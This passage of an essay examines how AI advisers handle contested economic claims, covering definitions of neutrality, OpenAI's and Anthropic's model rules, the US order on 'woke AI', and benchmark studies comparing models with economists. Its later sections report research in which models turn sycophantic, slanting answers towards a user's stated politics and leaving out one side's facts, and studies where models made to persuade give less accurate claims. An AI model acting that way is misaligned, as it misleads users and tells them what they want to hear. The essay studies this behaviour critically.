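But somebody still has to estimate the warranted weights, and may get them wrong. When one newspaper misjudges a dispute, readers can find another that judges it differently, but a widely used AI adviser may repeat the same misjudgement to everyone who asks. The measure also does little to protect the least supported views, since leaving out one with a warranted weight of 0.02 barely changes it, even though some correct views start out with that little support.

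An adviser can reduce this risk by explaining a dissenting view fully enough for the user to test it, even if that takes more space than its share of expert support, and then stating plainly how few experts hold it. For example, Michael Greenstone dissented on the New York rent freeze on the grounds that rent-stabilised apartments form a largely separate market. An adviser could explain this reason in two sentences, and the user would then know to check whether investment in other housing holds up if the freeze goes ahead.

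## Neutrality and whether an AI adviser should give a verdict

An adviser that explains a dissenting view and says how few experts hold it still has to decide whether to add that the view is wrong. Many people would tell it to stay neutral, but people use "neutral" in at least four senses, and these can call for different answers to the same question.

### Four meanings of neutrality

Neutrality can mean taking no side, holding both sides to the same standards, weighting each view by the evidence for it, or being seen as fair by people of all political leanings. Suppose a user asks, "Since tax cuts pay for themselves, shouldn't Congress cut income tax?"

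| Meaning | An answer that is neutral in this sense |
|---|---|
| Taking no side | Supporters say the cut would pay for itself. Critics say it would add to the deficit. |
| Equal standards | The test is whether revenue would be higher than without the cut. A spending programme that supposedly pays for itself has to pass the same test. |
| Weight in proportion to evidence | At today's rates the cut would almost certainly lose revenue. Its effect on growth is less certain. |
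| Being seen as fair | Cuts from very high rates can recover much of their cost, but today's rates aren't that high. There are other reasons to want lower taxes. |

An AI adviser can appropriately take no side on the last part of the question, which depends partly on how large a government the user wants, but taking no side on the claim about revenue creates false balance.

Even-handedness requires equal standards, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. An adviser that accepted both the story about Ford's workers paying for their own raise and the story about Reagan's tax cuts would treat left and right alike and be wrong about both. Equal standards don't produce equal results either. Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies in 2020 and found that many programmes for the health and education of poor children eventually paid for themselves. An adviser that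 accepts this finding and rejects the claim that cutting income tax today would raise revenue has not favoured the left, provided it asked the same question of both.

Whether people see an answer as fair depends partly on their own views, so even careful wording may not satisfy everyone. In a study published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour.

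In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of answers that 24 AI models had given to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean, but Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, respondents rated them as less slanted, and Republicans grew slightly more interested in using the models.

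Both parties saw the lean, so it is hard to attribute the result to Republican suspicion. But the respondents were judging slant, and an accurate answer can look slanted. To many people, saying that tax cuts lose revenue probably sounds left-wing, and saying that rent control reduces the supply of housing probably sounds right-wing. More ambivalence would make either statement look more neutral but also make it less accurate. So when people see a slant in an answer about values, the adviser has probably done something wrong, but when they see one in a factual answer, it is a reason to recheck the facts, and the answer may still be correct.

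### OpenAI's rule

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the public rulebook for its models, OpenAI separated factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and on moral ones it should usually give context without taking a stance. Where a topic has several perspectives, the model should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

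That works when the accepted view is also the well-supported one. Folk economic narratives are often widely accepted and poorly supported, and OpenAI did not explain which of the two should then prevail, or whose acceptance counts. Suppose that acceptance means acceptance by the public, and let p be the share of people who believe a claim, w the weight it warrants on the evidence and λ the importance that the adviser attaches to acceptance. The claim then receives a weight of

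a = λp + (1 − λ)w

and the share of weight that the answer misplaces is

D = λ|p − w|

In the survey by Sapienza and Zingales, 76 percent of the public thought that "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment, compared with 11 percent of the economists. If the evidence warrants a weight of 0.2 and the adviser counts public acceptance and evidence equally, the claim gets 0.48, which is close to an even split.

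The problem is smaller but remains if acceptance means acceptance by experts. For example, the Clark Center panel largely agreed on whether a rent cap would reduce inequality, although the evidence was thin. Blending expert agreement with the strength of the evidence would hide that difference from the user.

On a better reading of "attention", how widely a view is accepted can decide whether an adviser discusses it, and the evidence can decide what the adviser says about it. If three-quarters of the public believe a false story, the adviser should call it false but still explain it fully, because the user has probably heard it and may believe it.

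### The sample answer on taxing the wealthy

OpenAI included an approved answer to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" to show how the model should handle such topics. The answer has 54 words on the benefits of higher taxes and 64 on the harms, then ends with a sentence about balancing revenue, economic impact and values.

If an AI adviser should favor the view that most people accept, it should lean towards higher taxes on high incomes. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 58 percent of American adults wanted higher tax rates on household income above $400,000.

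Some claims in the answer have much stronger evidence than others. It is well established that higher taxes on the wealthy can raise revenue, since the top federal rate is far below most estimates of the rate that would raise the most. Their effect on growth is less certain. Owen Zidar found in 2019 that tax cuts for the top tenth of American earners had little effect on employment, while cuts for everyone else increased it more. But the 2017 corporate tax cut raised investment.

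The answer also includes a warning that the wealthy may move away, but that risk depends on which government levies the tax. Cristobal Young and colleagues studied the tax records of Americans earning a million dollars or more and found in 2016 that few moved to another state for lower taxes. Moving abroad helps an American even less, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. But when Denmark introduced a special low tax rate for highly paid foreigners, their number roughly doubled.

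OpenAI's sample makes none of these distinctions. Its wording favours the tax, which "can generate significant revenue", while opponents "suggest" that it "could" slow growth. However, the arguments against the tax get more space. Readers can't tell from the wording or the length how well supported any of the claims is, so the answer doesn't follow OpenAI's own rule. OpenAI may have meant it mainly as a model of tone, and the tone is reasonable because it is calm and doesn't lecture.

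The sample also mentions fairness, which is a value and has no evidential support to measure. Only acceptance is left to measure, so a strict reading of the rule would give popular values more room than unpopular ones. It seems better to mention all values that a sizable number of people hold and let the user rank them.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced that rulebook on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganised the rules around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. For instance, it should not judge the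 Ford story less strictly because the person repeating it is obviously fond of it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the permission more broadly, reporting that the model can take a side when asked. Writing the case for rent control at a user's request is much easier to defend than telling the user that rent control is a good idea. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

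Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also override the default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can do this, so that the model's factual stance doesn't drift unnoticed. But the person reading the answers may never see the instruction. A landlords' association could build a housing adviser that argues against rent control, and tenants who used it might think its answers were neutral. OpenAI has promised not to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

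### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models is *Claude’s Constitution*, from January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The document's other requests are similar to earlier ones listed in *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*: factual accuracy, neutral terms, the strongest version of a view when someone asks for it, and no unsolicited political opinions.

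The rule calls for several perspectives where either empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Almost every economic policy lacks a moral consensus, so an adviser that applies the rule to a whole question will offer several perspectives on everything, including whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. The rule works well when the adviser applies it to each claim separately. The adviser can then give one answer about supply, where there is something near an empirical consensus, and several perspectives on whether to favour current or future tenants.

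Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair because it is fair. An adviser that won people's trust by softening an accurate answer would not meet that standard.

### The US rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits federal agencies to buying models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks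 for them or can readily see them.

Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 requires agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. It also requires a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Vendors don't have to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The order lets vendors meet the disclosure requirement with documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so a public rulebook like OpenAI's can form part of a company's compliance.

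The two principles agree as long as an accurate answer favours no political side. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found in 2019 that American buyers bore almost the whole cost of the tariffs imposed in 2018, but the president who signed the order has often told voters that foreign countries pay. An adviser that reports the finding complies with the order as written, because it isn't manipulating its answer. An official who disliked the answer could still call it partisan, and the order contains no test for distinguishing an accurate but unwelcome answer from a slanted one.

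The rules apply only to federal purchases, but they may influence what everyone else gets. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* points out that answers can include lines about respecting traditional values and institutions, and concludes that the company is moving Claude into line with current political demands. One phrase is weak evidence of that, since a model that had leaned left would need a similar correction under any government. The worry is more serious if neutrality means perceived fairness, because perceptions shift with whoever is complaining loudest, while the evidence on a question like tariffs doesn't change after an election.

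*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI never defined bias and was training ChatGPT to act like a neutral tool, which has little to do with seeking the truth. An adviser can avoid opinions, emotional language and one-sided coverage and still repeat a false story about wages.

### Why nobody can be fully neutral

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be free of political bias, because developers choose the training data and algorithms, users influence the answers by how they ask, and people disagree about what counts as neutral. The paper draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline used for comparison, and that different baselines can lead to conflicting judgments.

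In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's version of that year's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, under which many of the 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. Compared with a future in which those cuts continued, the bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. An adviser that gives only one of these figures takes a political side by choosing a baseline, even if unintentionally.

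Raz also thought that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers, where a model can refuse, avoid the political part of the question, present the range of reasonable views, or openly state that its answer leans one way. The others apply to a whole system or to the market, where people could choose among models with different leanings.

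Each approach has a drawback. An adviser that refuses to answer leaves the user with the story they came with. Presenting all reasonable views can create false balance, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A market of models with different leanings would let people pick an adviser that confirms their favourite stories. For the budget bill, openness is easy and sufficient, because the adviser can give both figures and name the baseline for each.

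The impossibility argument is a strong objection to neutrality as taking no side at all. It is a much weaker objection to neutrality as equal standards or proportionate weight, because an adviser can achieve these to varying degrees and others can point out specific failures.

### Withhold verdicts on political questions

People who want an AI adviser to set out the arguments on political questions without giving a verdict usually begin with how many people it reaches. A columnist who favours rent control influences some readers, but a model that favoured it would push hundreds of millions of users towards the same view. They add that nobody authorised a developer to do this. OpenAI describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy" and the purpose of its models as "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

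There is good evidence that conversations with AI can change political views. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, models argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

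In a study published in *Science* the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue increased persuasiveness by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. Among people who had disagreed, conversations that combined the most effective methods shifted opinion by about 26 points. A month after ordinary conversations, more than a third of the effect remained.

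Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Only 62 percent of claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to fill its arguments with information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setup, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

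These models were instructed to persuade, so the figures are an upper limit for an adviser that only adds a sentence saying which view is stronger. A separate 2025 experiment by Fisher and other colleagues was closer to ordinary use. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known policies, such as rules on apartment buildings, and divide up a city budget with a model's help. Some of the models had a hidden liberal or conservative slant, and people's opinions and budgets moved towards that slant even when it went against their own party.

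The evidence therefore supports the premise about reach, but it doesn't show that withholding verdicts would solve the problem. In both large studies, models persuaded mainly by supplying facts and evidence, and in Lin's experiments a model that could not use them was much less persuasive. An adviser that gave no verdict but presented a skewed selection of facts would still persuade people. The loss of accuracy is a good reason not to try to persuade anyone, but a weaker reason not to tell a user what the evidence supports.

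Few users ask for an endorsement. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly one political conversation in 600, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A rule against endorsements is easy to justify, but it has almost no effect on the adviser's influence.

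The position also assumes that silence is neutral, but OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" in its own 2025 rulebook, because a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. OpenAI was writing about refusals, but an answer that discusses a false claim without calling it false has a similar effect, because it helps whoever is already telling the story.

Finally, someone has to decide which questions are political. Whether a tax cut pays for itself is a factual question, even though parties disagree about it. If an adviser withheld its verdict whenever parties disagreed, a politician could protect any false claim from correction by repeating it until the other side objected.

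### Report what experts think

Others think the adviser should describe the balance of expert opinion and give no view of its own. They argue that users can't check the studies and that experts are the best available guide. The adviser can also report that 28 of 40 economists rejected a claim without taking a side, because that is a fact about economists. Simon Wren-Lewis's complaint that the BBC weighted views by their support among politicians also supports this approach.

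The reasons for and against trusting economists apply here too, but this position has further problems. One is that nobody has surveyed experts on most folk economic narratives. No survey of historians covers Ford's motives in 1914, for example, so the adviser has to estimate what historians would say from what they have written. That requires judging their arguments, so the adviser is hardly staying out of the dispute.

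Even when a poll exists, the adviser chooses which result to report. In the 2013 poll on a $9 minimum wage, 13 panelists expected noticeable harm and four denied that the rise was desirable. Reporting only the first result would leave a very different impression from reporting only the second. The adviser can reduce this problem by giving the result that matches the user's claim and adding the other if the user is asking about policy.

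A tally of economists' opinions also gives the user no reasoning to examine. Someone who distrusts economists can dismiss all 28, but they can check the arithmetic of Ford's raise without trusting anyone. Expert opinion is most useful where no such check is available, as with the effect of a rent freeze on investment.

### Judge the facts and leave the values

In the remaining position, the adviser judges each empirical claim and states its confidence, and the user supplies the values. Economists have long defended a similar division for themselves. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that economics deals with ascertainable facts and ethics with valuations and obligations. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disinterested citizens disagree about policy mostly because they predict different consequences. In his example, supporters of a minimum wage expect it to reduce poverty, and opponents expect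 it to increase poverty.

Friedman was probably too optimistic in predicting that settling the facts would settle most policy disputes. Some economists in the 2013 poll expected a higher minimum wage to do harm and still did not oppose it. But the position doesn't depend on his prediction, only on facts and values being separable enough for the adviser to judge one without the other.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a claim requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough, and how good it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more proof that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, an adviser that states flatly that a $15 minimum wage costs jobs has already taken a view on whether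 it would be worse to discourage a useful policy or to encourage a harmful one.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a claim is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this and argued that settling on a probability is also a kind of acceptance. He was strictly right, but an adviser that puts the chance of significant job losses at about one in three still leaves the user much more of the decision than one that answers yes or no. This is a reason for calibration besides accuracy.

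An adviser's choice of facts can also reflect its values, as when it reports only what NAFTA did for the average American. To avoid this, the adviser should also report what NAFTA did for the group the user seems to care about.

The most practical objection to giving a verdict is that it may be wrong and mislead people. That risk is a reason to show the evidence behind each judgment and to say less where the evidence is weak. It isn't a reason to withhold all judgment, because even a balanced summary requires the adviser to judge which facts matter.

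An adviser can also leave values to the user and still help the user think about them. OpenAI points out that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values, and that applies to the adviser as much as to the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the October 2026 rules warn against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, but allow it to raise consequences that the person has overlooked. A user who supports rent control for the sake of an elderly neighbour may not have thought about people who will be looking for a flat in ten years. The adviser can mention those people without assuming that the user will change their mind.

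The adviser can also give a verdict that depends on the user's aim. If the user says that keeping current tenants in their homes matters most, the adviser can reply that rent control helps with that but probably makes later tenants somewhat worse off. If the user cares most about how many homes there will be, it can reply that rent control is likely to reduce the number. Both replies are definite answers, and a user who disagrees can see whether they disagree with the evidence or with the aim.

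## What current models do with disputed economics

An adviser that judges the facts and leaves the values to the user has to know what economists think and what studies have found, and give people of different politics the same account of both. Researchers have tested models on each of these, using panel statements, published findings and policy questions. These tests didn't use whole stories like the one about Ford's wages, so the results apply best to the individual claims within a story.

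### How well models match economists

Gürdal and Torul gave 885 statements from the Clark Center's panels to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain the choice in a sentence or two, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the panelists' most common answer.

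| | Gave the panel's commonest answer | Mean confidence out of 10 | Answered "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 6.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 8.0 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 6.5 | 33% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 52% | 7.3 | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45% | 8.4 | 1% |
| Individual economists | 52% | 5.8 | 26% |

The economists' figure for "uncertain" leaves out "no opinion", an answer the models didn't have.

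Most models gave the most common answer more often than a typical panelist did. This doesn't make them better economists, because a panelist who disagrees with the majority may be right, and a model that has only learned what economists usually say will score well. When models gave a different answer, it was usually close to the most common one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common answer on 97 percent of the statements, but one step can be the difference between calling a claim open and endorsing it.

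All 15 models did 3 to 16 percentage points worse on the 134 statements about what someone should do than on statements of fact. Answers about what someone should do depend partly on values, so less of each answer can be right or wrong.

The models also agreed with each other more often than economists did. Two models gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for two economists. On the third of the statements that most divided the panel, the figures were 61 and 31 percent. Some of this agreement comes from the task, because models that each try to give a typical economist's answer will tend to agree. Even so, a user who gets the same answer from three AI advisers has learned less than they would from three economists who agreed.

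### The missing "strongly agree"

Economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1 percent of their responses, and the models chose it in 0.1 percent of theirs. Gürdal and Torul think the most likely reason is training that pushes models towards neutral answers. But the economists' figure is a share of individual votes, while the models' figure is based on each model's single answer to each statement. If three of ten economists strongly agree with a statement, five agree and two are uncertain, their rate of "strongly agree" is 30 percent, but their most common answer is "agree". If every statement drew votes like these, a model that always gave the panel's most common answer would never choose "strongly agree".

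A fairer comparison would use the share of statements on which "strongly agree" was the panel's most common answer. That share is probably below 13.1 percent but unlikely to be zero, since economists are close to unanimous on some statements. Four of the five models in the table never chose "strongly agree", and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it about 12 times in 885. So the models probably do avoid the strongest answer, but by less than the difference between the two percentages. If so, users won't be able to tell from the models' answers whether a view is nearly unanimous or held by an ordinary majority.

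Gürdal and Torul also measured how strongly the models' explanations agreed or disagreed with each statement. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five possible answers, then gave each answer more weight the more closely a model's explanation resembled its sample. On average, "strongly agree" received 22 percent of the weight and "strongly disagree" 14 percent, which would mean that the models' explanations take stronger positions than their answers. However, the method turns tiny differences in wording into large differences in weight. A sample that is closer by 0.01, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, gets 2.7 times the weight. The answers inferred from the explanations matched the panel only 28 to 38 percent of the time, far less often than the models' own answers did, so some of the apparent strength may be noise.

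### Confidence where economists split

The models' average error was larger when the economists on the panel were more divided and when more of them were uncertain. The models also did slightly worse on more recent statements, but about three-quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for disagreement and uncertainty.

Part of this result comes from the scoring method. The panel was almost evenly split on the $9 minimum wage, for example, so a vote or two could have changed which answer counted as correct. When a panel is that divided, a model can understand the evidence perfectly and still miss the panel's most common answer.

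The confidence figures are more worrying. A well-calibrated adviser would be less confident about disputed claims, but some models hardly adjusted. When the standard deviation of the panel's votes rose by half a point on the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 1.25 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1's by only about 0.35. No model's average confidence was more than 0.57 points higher when it matched the panel than when it didn't. On the most divisive statements, confidence was a useful guide for several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but almost uninformative for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

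Thirteen of the 15 models were nevertheless better calibrated than the economists by one standard measure, the average gap between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers, with a confidence of 7 read as 70 percent. The gap was 6 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for the economists and 39 for Grok 4.1. But the Clark Center doesn't ask panelists how likely they are to agree with the majority. An economist who is sure of a minority view counts as badly calibrated by this measure even if the view is correct.

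### Predicting what studies found

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, tested models against published results instead of opinions. They took working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals and used AI models to extract 10,490 causal claims. Each item describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession and its effect on employment. The tested model must predict whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect.

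The best models answered correctly about 84 percent of the time on the basic task. Across all tasks, average accuracy was 78 percent when the study had found an increase and 64 percent when it had found a decrease, but only 35 percent for mixed effects and 19 percent for no significant effect.

Expecting every policy to have an effect is a serious weakness in an adviser on popular economic stories, because the right correction is often that the supposed cause made little difference. A model with this expectation will tend to support either the story or its opposite. The models may predict effects because journals publish few studies that find none, which makes the prediction usually correct for published work. "No significant effect" can also mean that a study was too small to detect one.

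### Findings that divide left and right

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used the same items to test whether models are more reliable when the evidence favours one political side. They asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which result a supporter of government intervention would expect for each item and which a supporter of free markets would expect. The models saw the title of the paper each item came from, but not its result. An item counted as ideologically contested if the majority answers for the two sides differed.

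This produced 1,056 contested items. The study's finding matched what supporters of intervention would expect in 507 of them, what supporters of markets would expect in 371, and neither in the other 178.

All 20 models that Lee and colleagues tested did worse on contested items than on the rest. The commercial models averaged 61 percent accuracy on contested items and 75 percent on the others. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the study had favoured the intervention side than when it had favoured the other side.

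| Model | Right when the study favoured intervention | Right when the study favoured markets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

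The average gap was 8.5 points for commercial models and 14.2 for models whose weights anyone can download. The gap was largest for health care findings (20 points) and close to zero for trade (1 point), although only 38 items concerned trade.

A gap like this can arise without any political preference. Of the 878 findings that favoured one side, 58 percent favoured intervention. Suppose a model knows the result for a share k of these items and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side's answer 58 percent of the time. Then

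accuracy = k + (1 − k)(0.58² + 0.42²)

gap = (1 − k)(0.58 − 0.42)

The 20 models' average accuracy was about 66 percent, which makes k about 0.3 and the predicted gap about 11 points. The actual gap averaged 10.5 points. So a model that had learned only how often each side is right in the leading journals would show about the gap that Lee and colleagues found. But the calculation doesn't explain the differences between models. It predicts a gap of about 10 points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, whose actual gaps were −3.3 and +20.3.

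Lee and colleagues tested whether findings that favoured markets were harder to predict. They had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5, then matched items from the two sides by topic and rating, which gave 352 on each side. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but the check relies on one model's ratings. It also can't rule out the guessing explanation, because matching the items doesn't change how a model guesses.

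The ideological labels are another weak point because AI models assigned them. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels, one accepting 94 percent and the other 98 percent, but approving a label is easier than producing one. If the four models shared a misconception about what free-market supporters expect, the professors could have missed it.

Treating published findings as the truth is a bigger problem. Each result comes from one study in one setting, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published record may reflect which questions researchers choose and which results journals accept. Two teams have reached different conclusions about how California's $20 fast-food minimum wage affected jobs, and a benchmark that included only one of their studies would mark the other team's answer as an error. Extracting findings from the papers also introduces mistakes. Economists who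 checked a sample of the items that had passed the original benchmark's filters rejected about one in seven.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Gürdal and Torul report that models lean towards market-oriented economists, which seems to contradict the lean towards intervention. They compared models' answers with those of two groups of economists. The first group was from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, where free-market views are traditionally strong, and the second was from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, where they are weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the first group 3.8 points more often than with economists at other institutions, and with the second group 1.9 points more often. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1.8 and 1.9.

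This effect is small, at one or two answers in every hundred. Gürdal and Torul describe a market-oriented bias in 13 of the 15 models because those models matched economists at Chicago and Hoover more often than economists at other institutions. Only 10 models matched the Chicago and Hoover economists more often than they matched those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Where economists work is also a poor guide to their views, since Gordon and Dahl found that panelists from the same university were no more likely to agree with each other than those from different ones.

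The same paper contains evidence for the opposite lean. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu, who is more open to intervention, and John Cochrane, who favours markets. They then picked out 346 statements on which these two imitations clearly disagreed. The explanations of 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. This is weaker evidence than the votes because it depends on how well one model can impersonate two economists.

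The two studies' results can both be true, because one compares a model's opinions with those of particular economists and the other compares its predictions with study results. A model can agree with Chicago economists that rent control reduces supply and still wrongly expect a study of a health subsidy to find a benefit. Where the same models appear in both studies, the results are fairly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest market tilt of the five models in the first table and was also slightly better at predicting findings that favoured markets, while GPT-5.2 showed no market tilt and was better at predicting findings that favoured intervention.

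Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models. In some families, the gap that Lee and colleagues found shrank in newer models, from 9.8 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.4 in Gemini 3 Flash and from 9.2 in Grok 3 to 1.6 in Grok 4.1 Fast, but only from 13.6 in GPT-4o to 10.2 in GPT-5.2. Today's models may therefore show a smaller gap. But a newer model isn't always better. Grok 4.1 matched the Clark Center panel on 45 percent of statements, down from 59 percent for its predecessor, Grok 4.

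### When the user's view shows

None of these tests gave the model any sign of what the person asking believed. In real conversations people often reveal their beliefs, and models can then be sycophantic, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to economic advice in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each item contained evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22 percent and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12 percent. Some prompts also described the user's political type, included a paragraph with the user's opinion, or did both. Three AI judges, two of them among the 13 models tested, scored the slant of each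 answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

Models differed greatly in how their answers changed with the user's politics. Llama 3.3-70B's answers to users who stated left-wing and right-wing opinions were 10.3 points apart, while Qwen3-32B's were 1.1 apart. Kimi K2.5's answers moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. But when Kimi had only the user's political type, its answers to left-wing and right-wing users were 15.8 points apart, a gap that a test using only stated opinions would have missed.

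The judges also recorded how the answers became one-sided.

| What the model knew about the user | Treated one position as the only defensible one | Left out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political type | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

For instance, someone who has praised a minimum wage might get an accurate account of the higher pay and nothing about possible effects on jobs. Fu and colleagues asked the models for an opinion, which probably encouraged slanted answers, and the AI judges' slant scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.63). These figures are therefore less reliable as a measure of how common omissions are than as evidence that a user's stated opinion makes them more common.

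Loaded premises have a similar effect. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten political topics, using questions with opposing assumptions. For example, one question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, while its counterpart might mention immigration's contribution to growth. In free-text answers, every model's stance shifted towards the premise, by 0.7 to 2.2 points on a five-point scale. Some of that shift may be legitimate, because a question about public services calls for different facts from a question about growth. The topics included health care and Brexit but not taxes, wages or rents.

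That study included two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Their answers to the same survey question differed by 0.68 and 0.61 points depending on whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. These gaps were smaller than those of any downloadable model in the comparison, so the problem seems smaller in the newer models, though it is still present.

Models may also shift their answers more for conservative users than for progressive ones. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from American opinion surveys. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only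 to between 85 and 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models already leaned left, so they had less room to move in that direction. Most of the questions were about opinions, where a shift is less harmful than on a factual question such as whether a tax cut raised revenue.

The *EconCausal* tests come closer to that kind of question, because a user who repeats a folk economic narrative is in effect giving the model a finding. Lee and colleagues gave 19 models the result of one study, such as the effect of a subsidy on insurance take-up in one Chinese province, and asked for the result of a related study done elsewhere. When the two results differed, seeing the first lowered the models' accuracy from 56 to 44 percent. When the results were the same, it raised accuracy from 83 to 88 percent.

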